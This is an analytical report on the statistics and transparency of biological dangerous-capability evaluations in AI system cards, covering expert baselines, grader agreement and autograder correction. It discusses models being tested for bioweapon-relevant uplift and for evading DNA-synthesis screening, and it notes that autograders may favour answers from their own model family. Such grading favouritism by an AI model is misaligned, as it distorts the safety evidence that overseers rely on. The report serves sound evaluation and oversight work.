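"Expert" can mean a doctoral student with a year in the laboratory or someone who has spent decades on biological weapons defence. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate a full description with an invented group of 15 people. All 15 have PhDs in relevant fields and between 4 and 28 years of experience. The developer recruited them through a contractor's network, through referrals and by contacting researchers who had recently published papers. The developer discloses that 13 are based in the United States and that few have worked directly on weapons. They had eight hours for the test and could use the internet and molecular modelling software, but not AI assistants. They earned $200 an hour, plus a bonus of up to $200 for a high score, and spent an average of 7.5 minutes on each question.

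The way experts are recruited and tested can change the human baseline. People who are hurried, poorly paid or without their usual references will probably do worse than they would at work, which makes the model look more capable by comparison. Experts from one laboratory may share the same blind spots, in which case 15 of them provide less information than 15 from different laboratories. Developers also sometimes shorten the test for people to save money, so the experts and the model answer different sets of questions. Readers therefore need to know which questions each person answered and how the developer chose those questions.

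The number of people matters as much as the number of questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend calculating the necessary sample size in advance, citing Wei and colleagues (2025), who found that human baselines in machine learning often rest on small samples. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a developer needs about 32 experts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true ten-point gap between their average and the model's score. This assumes the model's score is measured without error.

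Developers should also publish the spread of the experts' scores, which readers need to work out how many individual experts the model would beat. The confidence interval around the experts' average doesn't show this spread, because it narrows as more people take the test, even when their scores vary just as much.

### How virologists took the VCT

SecureBio gave each virologist a set of questions in the areas they had named as their expertise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that 36 experts took part. The experts could use the internet, according to Ho and Berg's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (2025).

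This design gives the experts a fair chance, since few virologists work with every kind of virus. But the experts' average and a model's score on the whole test come from different mixtures of questions, so it is better to compare each expert with the model on that expert's own questions. OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts on their own questions, or 34 experts if all 36 were included. If the 36 are treated as a sample from a larger group of similar virologists, the Wilson interval for the share that o3 would beat is 82% to 98%.

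The low human scores don't mean that the virologists knew little about virology. The select-all rule lowers their scores and exaggerates their distance from the model. If each question had five statements and people judged them independently, someone who was right about 74% of the statements would score 22%, while GPT-5.5's 52% would correspond to being right about 88% of them. (VCT questions actually have between four and ten statements, so this is only a rough guide.)

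The experts may also have lost some marks because virologists disagree about how to solve the problems. The answer key records the approach that a few virologists agreed was right for each problem, and another competent virologist might choose a different one. SecureBio suggests that models do well partly because their training data contain a lot of expert consensus. A model could therefore be better than most virologists at predicting what virologists would agree on, without being as far ahead at getting experiments to work.

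### How the choice of baseline changes the verdict

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) gives two expert baselines for a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that people rarely write down). The median expert scored 57%, and the "consensus" of the experts scored 80%. Every model OpenAI tested scored between the two. Depending on the baseline, OpenAI could truthfully have reported that its models beat the typical expert or that they fell short of the expert consensus.

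The consensus baseline is the score of an imaginary panel that gives the experts' most common answer to each question. Such a panel can score much higher than its individual members. Suppose each expert has a 57% chance of answering a four-option question correctly, and their errors are independent and evenly spread over the wrong options. If ties are broken at random, the most common answer would be right about 67% of the time with three such experts and about 77% with five. Real experts share misconceptions, so the gain will usually be smaller. But the consensus score depends on the size of the panel, which OpenAI does not report for this test.

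OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds a third baseline, the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%. All the models in that card beat this expert, but none beat the consensus. In September 2026, OpenAI reported results for GPT-6 Astra on the same test and on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols. It gave each score as marked, along with an upper limit that counts refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct.

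| Test | Median expert | 80th-percentile expert | Expert consensus | Astra, as marked | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 57% | 63% | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA, 108 questions | 42% | 54% | 57% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

OpenAI uses the consensus as its level of concern for the tacit-knowledge test but the 80th percentile for ProtocolQA, and does not explain the difference. The choice matters on the tacit-knowledge test, where Astra's score as marked is 38 out of 60. That is ten questions short of the consensus, but level with the 80th-percentile expert if that person answered all 60 questions. On ProtocolQA, Astra is just below the median expert as marked and just above if refusals are counted as correct, so whether it trails a typical specialist depends on how OpenAI treats refusals.

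A high baseline makes it easier to conclude that a model is below the level of concern. OpenAI's High threshold in biology concerns models that could help novices, who may have no specialist to ask. A model that did no better than the median expert could still be very useful to them. For a rule-out claim about novices, the median expert score is therefore a better baseline than the expert consensus, and the score of novices with internet access would be better still. Comparing a model with the best experts makes more sense when the claim is that it could replace people with rare skills.

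High percentiles are also difficult to estimate from small groups. OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, a test built from unpublished laboratory protocols, has a level of concern of 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores. There is a 7% chance that 12 randomly chosen experts would all score below the true 80th percentile for their profession. For the VCT, OpenAI estimates the 80th percentile as 31% by rounding up 30.8%, the 78th percentile of the 36 virologists' scores. The rounding hardly affects the comparison, because Astra scored 55.8%.

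### Working out whether the gap could be chance

In another of their invented examples, McCaslin and colleagues give experts an average of 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%, and a model an average of 47.3%, with an interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The two intervals overlap slightly, and a reader might conclude that the difference could easily be chance. This shortcut is too strict. The gap is 14.7 points, and the half-widths of the two intervals are 10.3 and 5.2 points. If the errors are independent, the half-width for the gap is

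√(10.3² + 5.2²) = 11.5 points.

The interval for the gap therefore runs from about 3 to 26 points. The experts did better on average, but their lead could be small or very large. Most of the uncertainty comes from the human scores, so recruiting more experts would narrow the interval much more than running the model again.

Independence means that an error in the experts' average makes an error in the model's average no more or less likely. Assuming independence is reasonable if the experts' interval covers only chance differences in who took part and the model's covers only variation between runs. The model's interval does seem to cover only variation between runs, because in the same set of examples its scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points over ten runs, which gives a half-width of 5.1 points.

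Neither interval includes the uncertainty from the choice of questions, some of which may suit people better than models. The invented test seems to have 32 questions, since the model's best run scored 68.8%, or 22 out of 32. If the true gap between experts and model varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 30 points, the choice of questions adds a standard error of 30/√32, or 5.3 points. The interval for the gap then runs from about −1 to 30 points, so the experts' lead is no longer clear.

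If the intervals for the model and the experts had both already accounted for the choice of questions, treating their errors as independent would make the interval for the gap too wide, as it does when two models take the same test. The evaluator can avoid both problems by calculating the gap on each question and publishing the standard error of the average gap, along with the variation between people and between runs.

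A model can also score below the experts' average and beat many of them. If the interval around 62% comes from 15 people, their scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points. If those scores follow a bell curve, roughly a fifth to a quarter of experts would score below the model's 47.3%.

### Claims that a model beat every expert

SecureBio reported that GPT-5.5 was in the "100th percentile" of human experts on all four of its static tests, meaning it outscored everyone who had taken them. How much this shows depends on how many people took each test, which SecureBio does not state in its write-up. If a model beats all 36 experts in a sample, as many as 8% of similar experts might still beat it. With ten experts, the figure rises to 26%. Reporting that a model "beat 36 of 36 experts" is therefore more informative than reporting "100th percentile".

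The number of questions each expert answered also matters. SecureBio states in its text on World Class Biology that GPT-5.5 beat all the experts, but a figure caption mentions one exception, who answered only two questions. That result is weak evidence that the expert knows more than the model, because someone who would get 30% of such questions right in the long run has a 9% chance of getting both right, a perfect score that no model could beat.

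Excluding an expert who did well on only a few questions is sensible, but the same rule should apply to experts who did badly. If an expert answered two questions and got both wrong, the model's higher score also means very little. Evaluators should set a minimum number of questions before they see the scores, exclude everyone who answered fewer, and report how many people they excluded. They should also report the typical number of questions experts answered and the range.

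Percentiles no longer track progress once a model outscores every expert. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol also beat every expert on all four tests, so a chart of percentiles would not show its nine-point gain on World Class Biology.

### What a baseline can show once models are ahead

Many models, including some that anyone can download, now beat the expert baselines on withheld biology tests. In Reflection AI's tests of Beam and 12 other models, all 13 scored at least 48.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, against an expert reference of 31%. SecureBio describes the 31% as a score that exceeds the experts' median, so the median must be lower. Reflection gives neither the number of experts nor the spread of their scores. Those details would have shown how many experts each model beat, though they would not have changed the finding that every model scored above the reference.

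Ho and Berg find a low score on a biology benchmark reassuring but a high one ambiguous. In early 2023, models mostly scored below experts on the public biology tests Ho and Berg examined. By June 2025, models had clearly passed the experts on most of them. Ho and Berg give more weight to the VCT because it is difficult and covers practical know-how, but they remain sceptical that a model's success on multiple-choice questions means it would really help an amateur. Some laboratory skills come only from physical practice, and a written test cannot measure them in people or models.

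Reflection instead based its conclusion on comparisons with other open models. These comparisons show whether a release adds to what is already available, but McCaslin and colleagues warn of a ratchet effect. If each of five successive models scores three points above the last, no single release looks alarming, though the total rise is 15 points. Developers should keep publishing an expert baseline, even after every model has passed it, because it makes the total rise visible.

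Comparison with experts can also show which mistakes a model still makes. A model that outscores every expert overall may fail some questions that most experts get right, and those mistakes could be the ones that would stop a novice who relies on the model. An evaluator with the marks for each question could publish the number of such failures without revealing the questions. Evaluators also need to check whether a model is right where the answer key is wrong. SecureBio found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it says expert knowledge might stop being a reliable yardstick. New specialists could review the disputed answers without knowing which came from the key.

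People and models may still perform differently on longer tasks, but human baselines for these tasks are less complete. SecureBio had expert scores for only three of the nine tasks in ABLE, its protein-design test. It reported that GPT-5.5 beat the median expert on ABC-Bench. SecureBio's scientists questioned GPT-5.6 Sol directly and found that it gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, but still needed human input because of its limited judgement and perspective.

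### When there is no human baseline

A human baseline is sometimes impossible or uninformative. The task might involve making a prohibited substance, or export-control law might make it hard to show the questions to enough specialists. Models may also be so far ahead of humans that another human score would add nothing. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who omit the baseline to explain why and to provide another way of interpreting the model's score.

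A developer whose model is well behind the leading ones can compare it with a stronger model. Other developers can ask experts what scores they would find concerning. In one invented example, eight biosecurity specialists use a modified Delphi process, in which people revise their estimates over several rounds, usually after seeing the group's anonymous answers. They agree that a score from 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and a higher score highly concerning. These thresholds help readers interpret a score, but they rely on the experts' ability to predict how test results relate to real danger, whereas a human baseline records what people actually did.

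OpenAI used expert judgement in this way for GPT-6 Astra. In one test, the model predicts how single changes to a human protein affect its function. After internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, OpenAI set the level of concern at 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI acknowledges that setting the level was difficult, but it doesn't publish the range of the experts' answers. If half of them had said 0.35 and half 0.85, the average would be 0.60, but half the experts would already consider Astra's score worrying.

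Existing software can provide another reference point. On the virus-shell test, which OpenAI also uses, a simple method based on a freely available protein model scores 0.288, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Astra scored 0.528, about three-quarters of the way from that score to OpenAI's level of concern, 0.600. This comparison shows how much the model adds to a tool that an attacker could already download, but not whether a specialist could do better. Dyno Therapeutics, which developed the test, gave its RNA task to 57 people, so human baselines are feasible for at least some work of this kind.

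Levels based on judgement can also change between system cards. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives its past levels of concern as 30% for the protein-binding test and 90% for the DNA-design test, citing a survey of 20 experts. It does not mention the 50% and 80% it used for GPT-5.5. Astra scored far below all four levels, so the changes did not affect the result. But a score of 40% on the protein test would have been below the 50% level and above the 30% one, and readers would have needed to know when and why OpenAI changed the level.

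## Showing how far graders agree

Comparing a model's score with an expert's makes sense only if both sets of answers were marked correctly. On a multiple-choice test, a computer can check each answer against the key. Open answers need a grader with judgement because a task may have several good solutions. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse biological data, gives the example of finding inherited variants in DNA sequences. An agent can use an established pipeline or a deep-learning program, and a grader who accepted only one of these methods would fail good work that used the other.

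Graders who use judgement disagree. A biologist may pass an answer that a colleague fails, and an autograder may be more lenient than either. Outsiders can't mark the answers to a withheld test, so the developer has to show that another competent grader would have given about the same score.

### What to report about the marking

For open-ended answers, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report who wrote the rubric, their qualifications, and whether anyone independently checked it. The other details they ask for depend on whether people or a model graded the answers.

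| Detail | Human graders | Autograder |
|---|---|---|
| Who marked | Number, qualifications, employer, recruitment and training | Which model, and any fine-tuning or added tools |
| How they marked | Instructions, number of graders per answer, and whether they knew who or what wrote it | Instructions, an example prompt (redacted if necessary), and number of marks per answer |
| How the marks were combined | Average, majority vote, discussion or a senior expert's decision | Average, median or majority vote |
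| Reliability | An agreement statistic | Agreement with experts or another autograder, and the size of the sample |

In one of their invented examples, three graders mark each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They disagree on 23% of the questions, discuss each one for 15 minutes, and exclude the 7% of answers they still can't agree on. As with refusals, excluding these answers leaves the overall score uncertain. If the model scored 60% on the rest, its overall score could be anywhere from 56% to 63%.

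The agreement statistic should come from the marks graders gave before any discussion. After discussion, they agree on every answer they kept, so readers can't use that agreement to judge how clear the rubric was.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of answers to which two graders gave the same mark. It can be high by luck. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

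κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how many answers each grader passed. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Here are two invented cases, each with 100 answers:

| | Balanced marks | Mostly passing marks |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders pass | 40 | 85 |
| Both graders fail | 40 | 5 |
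| Only the first passes | 10 | 5 |
| Only the second passes | 10 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.44 |

In the balanced case, each grader passes half the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. In the other case, it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is lower in that case, despite the higher raw agreement, because each grader failed ten answers but only five were failed by both.

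The result is the same with "pass" and "fail" swapped. If a model passes only a tenth of the items, two graders with 90% raw agreement could still disagree about most of the answers that at least one of them passed. Raw agreement is therefore especially uninformative for rule-out claims, which usually rest on low scores.

Kappa has a weakness too, because it depends on the model's score as well as on the graders. Suppose two graders each correctly mark 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, and make their mistakes independently. Kappa is 0.64 if half the model's answers are right but 0.39 if 90% are. A developer can avoid misleading readers by publishing the four counts in the table, from which anyone can calculate both statistics.

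Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It works with any number of graders, with partial credit, and when some graders skipped some answers. The formula is

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the average disagreement between marks for the same answer, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two marks drawn from the whole set. With pass/fail marking, disagreement is simply the share of pairs that differ. With numerical marks, it is usually the squared difference, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. In the second case above, 180 of the 200 marks are passes. Two marks drawn at random differ 18.1% of the time and the graders differ 10% of the time, so alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

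### How marking errors move the score

Suppose a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 85% of wrong ones. Statisticians call these rates sensitivity (q₁) and specificity (q₀). If the model's true score is θ, the observed score p has two parts, the correct answers that the grader accepts and the wrong answers that it accepts by mistake:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Multiplying out gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), and solving for the true score gives

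θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For an observed score of 50%, the corrected score is (0.50 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.90 − 1), or 46.7%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to autograders.

The same error rates can raise or lower a score:

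| True score | Observed score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 20% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 85% | 79% |
| 100% | 90% |

Grading errors make low scores too high, because there are many wrong answers to accept by mistake, and high scores too low, because there are many correct answers to reject. Scores that are too low are worse for a rule-out claim. If the level of concern is 80%, a model with a true score of 85% would appear to be just below it.

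An agreement statistic can't replace the two error rates. Suppose experts judge 50 of 100 answers to be correct. A lenient autograder passes all 50 and 20 of the wrong ones, while a strict autograder passes only 30 of the correct ones and none of the wrong ones. Both agree with the experts on 80 answers and have a kappa of 0.60, but the lenient one gives a score of 70% and the strict one 30%. *Skewed Score* (2025) makes the general point that standard agreement measures don't separate random noise from consistent bias, and proposes a statistical model that does. A confidence interval calculated from the marks reflects random marking errors but not consistent leniency.

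#### What the correction costs

The error rates are themselves estimates, from a sample of answers that experts have also marked. If that sample has m₁ correct answers and m₀ wrong ones, and the test has n answers, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately

√(p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

For one run of a 96-item test with an observed score of 50%, the uncorrected standard error is 5.1 points. Correcting for the error rates above, estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, raises it to 7.5 points. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, corrected 95% intervals contained the true score about 95% of the time, while uncorrected ones almost never did, except at a few values where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

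Many withheld tests are so small that the evaluator may not need the correction. An evaluator who can get 200 expert marks could instead use them on two full runs of the 96-item test, which would bring the standard error to 5.1 points or less. Lee and colleagues tried seven autograders on a large set of human preferences between chatbot answers. None was accurate enough to make correction more precise than direct marking with the same expert effort, though one was accurate enough on an easier set. Autograders make more sense when an evaluator has dozens of models to test.

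The correction is hardly usable with a poor grader. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when its denominator is small. If a grader accepts 60% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed score becomes a five-point error in the corrected score.

The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on the test as on the experts' sample. The sample can contain a different share of correct answers without causing bias, but its answers must be as hard to mark as the test's. Reusing error rates from an older model's answers is therefore risky, because a more capable model's wrong answers may be more convincing.

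### Checking an autograder against experts

In McCaslin and colleagues' example of good reporting, three experts with PhDs in microbiology re-mark a random sample of 192 of the 1,920 answers. Their marks have a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the autograder's. A rank correlation is useful, but it doesn't detect consistent leniency, because an autograder that gave every answer one point more than the experts did would still correlate perfectly with them.

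A random sample may also contain too few correct answers to estimate how often the autograder accepts them. If only 20 of the 192 answers are correct and the autograder accepts 18 of them, its true acceptance rate for correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. Developers should give the number of correct and wrong answers in the sample, as well as its total size.

*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) reports most of what a reader needs. In this test, agents analyse microscope images, and an autograder marks their methods against a checklist. A cell biologist marked 20 runs without seeing the autograder's decisions. On the 922 checklist points that both decided, they agreed 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.67. The autograder passed 27% of the points that the biologist failed, and failed 7% of those the biologist passed. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the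 autograder's overall pass rate was only two percentage points higher than the biologist's.

The autograder's errors cancelled out because the agents did fairly well. The published rates imply that the expert passed about 70% of the points. If the same error rates applied to an agent that deserved to pass only 10%, the autograder would pass about 34%. A developer who reported only that the autograder came "within two points of an expert" would give readers a figure that might not hold for the next model.

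There was only one expert, so some of the disagreements may have been the expert's mistakes. Agreement varied by topic, from a kappa of 0.87 on whether the agent understood its input to 0.47 on its choice of tools. The expert's checklist scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with whether the agents' results were right. The sample was small, but this suggests graders can apply a checklist consistently even if it doesn't measure success.

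#### Averages are more reliable than single marks

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents plan experiments, compared an autograder with two experts on predictive reasoning. For the models' average scores, the autograder's rank correlations with the experts were 0.86 and 0.92, close to the experts' 0.94 with each other. Agreement was lower for single answers, at 0.59 and 0.72 between the autograder and the experts and 0.65 between the two experts. *LabCompiler* (2026), which includes tasks on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, had two blinded experts re-mark 30% of the responses. On every task they checked, the experts' total was within two points of the autograder's.

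An autograder that is good enough for an overall average may be too erratic for statistics that depend on individual marks. Best-of-N scores are particularly vulnerable, because one mistaken pass is enough to count an item as solved. If an autograder accepts 15% of wrong answers and its errors are independent, an item the model fails on all ten attempts has an 80% chance of counting as solved.

#### Evidence from withheld biology tests

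In the RAND report *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues found preliminary signs that an autograder could match human experts at marking laboratory protocols. They called for a more rigorous study before anyone drew firm conclusions.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), by another RAND team, compared five ways of setting up an autograder on four tests, two of them withheld biology tests. The simplest method, which puts the whole rubric in one prompt, worked best. It cut the average marking error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline autograders, while more elaborate methods often did worse. In several cases it was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders, at less than a thousandth of the cost.

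This is weaker evidence for current dangerous-capability tests than it may seem. The non-experts on the biology test were three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology, so matching them is a low bar. The answers on that test came from Mistral-7B, a small model whose mistakes were probably easier to spot than a current model's. But the autograders, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also old, and newer models may grade better. Dev and colleagues recommend checking any autograder against experts in the field before using it.

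That check should use the test in question. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found that models ranked differently as graders on one computer-science exam than on another. The marking scale also affects agreement. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for agents that write research reports, switching from three levels to pass/fail raised agreement between people and autograders by about 20 points. Some of that gain is automatic, since even graders marking at random agree more often when they have fewer marks to choose from.

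### Favouritism and juries of models

McCaslin and colleagues cite earlier research in which autograders recognised answers from their own model family and scored them more favourably. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark short answers, including its own. Gemini showed no sign of favouritism, as its kappa with one human annotator was 0.97 on its own answers and 0.98 on GPT-4o's. But those questions had reference answers, which leave a grader much less room for preference than it would have when marking a long laboratory plan.

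One remedy is to have several models vote. If three graders are each right 85% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. The gain is smaller if the graders make some of the same mistakes, as models trained on similar text probably do.

Reflection AI used a jury of this kind, made up of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B, in its November 2026 report on Beam. On World Class Biology, the jurors decided by majority vote whether an answer was correct. On the task of evading DNA-synthesis screening, each juror gave a score from 0 to 1, and Reflection averaged the three scores. A juror that favours its own model family can change a majority vote only when the other two disagree, but it can raise the average score by as much as a third of a point. Using the median instead would have limited that influence.

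All three jurors were also among the 13 models that Reflection tested, and Beam was not on the jury, so any favouritism would have raised the scores of Beam's rivals. Reflection's safety argument is that Beam adds little to what other open models can already do. Inflated scores for those models would make that argument look stronger, even though they would put Reflection at a disadvantage in a contest for the best model.

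Some evidence suggests that favouritism did not decide the rankings. Kimi K3, a newer model related to one juror, came first on both jury-marked tests, but it also came first on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which a computer marks against an answer key. Beam came eighth on both that test and World Class Biology.

Reflection doesn't report how often the jurors in its biology results agreed with each other or with experts. It could calculate agreement between jurors from votes it already has. Thirteen models attempted 96 questions three times each, for 3,744 answers on World Class Biology alone. Having biologists mark a random sample would cost more, but only that would reveal mistakes that all three jurors share.

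### Verdicts from small expert panels

Sometimes one grader's scores determine the result. Reflection ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific background had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten with Beam's help and ten with Kimi K3's. One expert graded the plans against a rubric. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user's plan scored 56. If the expert had given that plan zero, the Kimi group's average would have been 1.0.

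Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero, which is the main evidence for Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. That conclusion depends on the expert not having been too strict, which another grader could have helped to check. Reflection reports that participants didn't know which model they were using, but not whether the expert knew. It acknowledges that the trial was small and treats it as one piece of evidence among several.

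Developers may come to rely more on expert judgement as models improve. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card, argues that the company has drifted from formal tests towards informal judgement when assessing the highest-risk abilities, partly because models keep reaching the top of the tests. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 noted that only three experts gave feedback on its ability to help with chemical weapons.

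Three experts can provide good evidence that a model has a dangerous ability. If one of them gets a correct and hazardous plan from it, other specialists can check the plan, and it doesn't matter how many people failed to get one. Three experts provide much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. Even if all three conclude that it does, as many as 63% of similar experts might disagree, because three experts drawn at random from a group with that much disagreement would still have a 5% chance of all reaching that conclusion. Longer conversations with the model would show more of what it can do, but they wouldn't reduce the uncertainty about what other experts would conclude.

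A small panel can be more convincing than this calculation suggests if the experts explain their verdicts. If an expert says that a plan would fail because two reagents are incompatible, another chemist can check the claim. A developer may be unable to publish that explanation, but it can publish how many experts covered each field, how many hours they spent, and each person's verdict before they conferred. It can also have all the experts rate the same transcripts and publish an agreement statistic.

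A rule-out verdict also requires evidence that the panel would have recognised expert-level help. The developer could mix a few plans written by specialists with the model's plans, without telling the panel which were which. If the panel also rated the specialists' plans as poor, its low ratings of the model's plans would be little evidence that the model can't give expert-level help.

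## What published system cards include and leave out

Published system cards contain examples of almost everything described so far, but the examples are spread across several companies' cards. The clearest evidence comes from the study in which Reed and colleagues graded three cards against STREAM.

### Three cards from spring 2025

The cards were OpenAI's for o3 (April 2025), Anthropic's for Claude 4 (May) and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro (June). The three researchers graded each chemical or biological benchmark separately. For most benchmarks, two of them first graded it independently and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then met to settle the differences, and took a majority vote in a few cases where they still disagreed. They had time for only one first-round grader on the Gemini card. Each company's safety team saw the grades and could object before they became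 final.

The sample probably makes the industry's reporting look better than it is, because Reed and colleagues picked cards that were unusually detailed for the time and passed over companies that had published too little to grade. On the other hand, all three cards came out before STREAM did, so no developer was trying to meet it. The graders had all helped write the standard, so they should be good at applying it but may not be neutral about whether its criteria are the right ones. They accept that reasonable people could grade some criteria differently. Their paper doesn't include how often the first-round graders agreed, though under STREAM developers should report that figure when people grade a model's answers.

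At least one card met 16 of 23 criteria at least partly, and eight of those fully. No card met the other seven. (STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for autograders. Counting each set of alternatives once gives 23.)

Those totals describe the best reporting found anywhere in the three cards. Individual benchmarks did much worse:

| Card | Benchmark | Criteria at least partly met |
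|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, a public set of biology tasks | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions; a public test of weapons-related knowledge | 5 of 19 |

The Opus 4 and Gemini rows show those cards' best results. The denominators for o3 and Opus 4 look swapped. Under STREAM's rules, 20 criteria apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline and 23 to an open-ended one, but the paper uses 20 for o3's open-ended test and 23 for Opus 4's multiple-choice tasks. If so, o3's best share would fall from 55% to 48% and Opus 4's would rise from 48% to 55%, making Anthropic's test the better documented. The paper also numbers the request for a sample question in three different ways (1.iii is correct) and labels the criterion on human scores 5.ii-a instead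 of 5.i-b. The checklist is the better source for criterion numbers.

All three developers ran a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), but only Google DeepMind labelled its confidence intervals. It omitted the experts' scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic both gave. Fixing these omissions would have taken very little work. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer can often copy missing details, such as the number of questions or the experts' results, from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

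Carelessness is a less plausible explanation for the seven criteria that no developer met. For example, no developer printed a sample question with its answer, described its elicitation methods in full, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

A sample question is most useful when the rest of the test is secret. Anthropic described its private 33-question test as covering biological weapons and specific steps towards making them. Readers can't tell from that description whether the questions ask for facts or plans, or whether a good answer is a general summary or a precise technical instruction. Publishing one question with the pathogen's name blacked out would have clarified much of this, and OpenAI had published redacted examples of that kind in 2024.

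### Biology tests in the GPT-6 Astra card

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and asked others to examine newer cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* is one such review. It compares the transparency of that card, and how much of it a reader could verify, with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

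OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra shows what had changed in a little over a year. The table covers seven of the card's biology tests, SecureBio's question-and-answer tests as OpenAI summarises them, and one cybersecurity test for contrast. A detail counts as present only if OpenAI's written description of that test includes it, which excludes intervals that appear only on a chart and general remarks elsewhere in the card.

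| Test | Item count | Interval | Results by category | Token or time limit | Human scores | Grader agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions | No | No | No | 12 experts | No |
| Virus-shell packaging | 1,100 sequences | No | No | No | No | Not needed |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | About half of 411 variants | No | No | No | No | Not needed |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Partly | No | No | No | No | Not needed |
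| Evolution of viruses that infect bacteria | No | No | No | No | No | Not needed |
| Protein binding (being retired) | 492 binding sites | No | No | No | No | Not needed |
| DNA design (being retired) | 550 tasks | No | No | No | No | Not needed |
| SecureBio's question-and-answer tests | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| ExploitBench (cybersecurity) | 41 flaws | No | No | Partly | No | Not needed |

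"Not needed" means that a program computes the score, so there are no human or model graders to disagree. OpenAI has moved most of its tests for the Critical threshold in biology to automatic scoring, with unpublished laboratory measurements as the answer key. Grader agreement, one of the six statistics, therefore doesn't need to be reported for these tests. The change also makes a human baseline more expensive, because specialists would need hours with the data and the software.

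#### What the item counts allow

TroubleshootingBench is the test that OpenAI documents best. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory protocols they had used, and altered several steps of any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, and independent experts reviewed their work. Astra scored 48.44%, above the 36.4% level of concern.

A single run of 156 questions marked right or wrong can't produce a score of 48.44%, because 75 correct answers make 48.08% and 76 make 48.72%. OpenAI must have averaged several runs, given partial credit or excluded some attempts. If it averaged complete runs with no partial credit, the number of runs was 7, 14, or at least 16. None of these is an obvious number to choose, so partial credit or exclusions may be more likely. If OpenAI had reported the number of runs and the marking rule, readers would know how it calculated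 the score.

The number of protocols is useful too. Questions about the same protocol may stand or fall together, so in the worst case the test has only 52 independent items. The standard error is then about 6.9 points, and the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is 37.0%, still just above the level of concern. An outsider can therefore confirm that a lucky choice of questions is an unlikely explanation for the result, although OpenAI's description has no interval. (The level of concern is itself an estimate from 12 experts, which is a larger weakness.)

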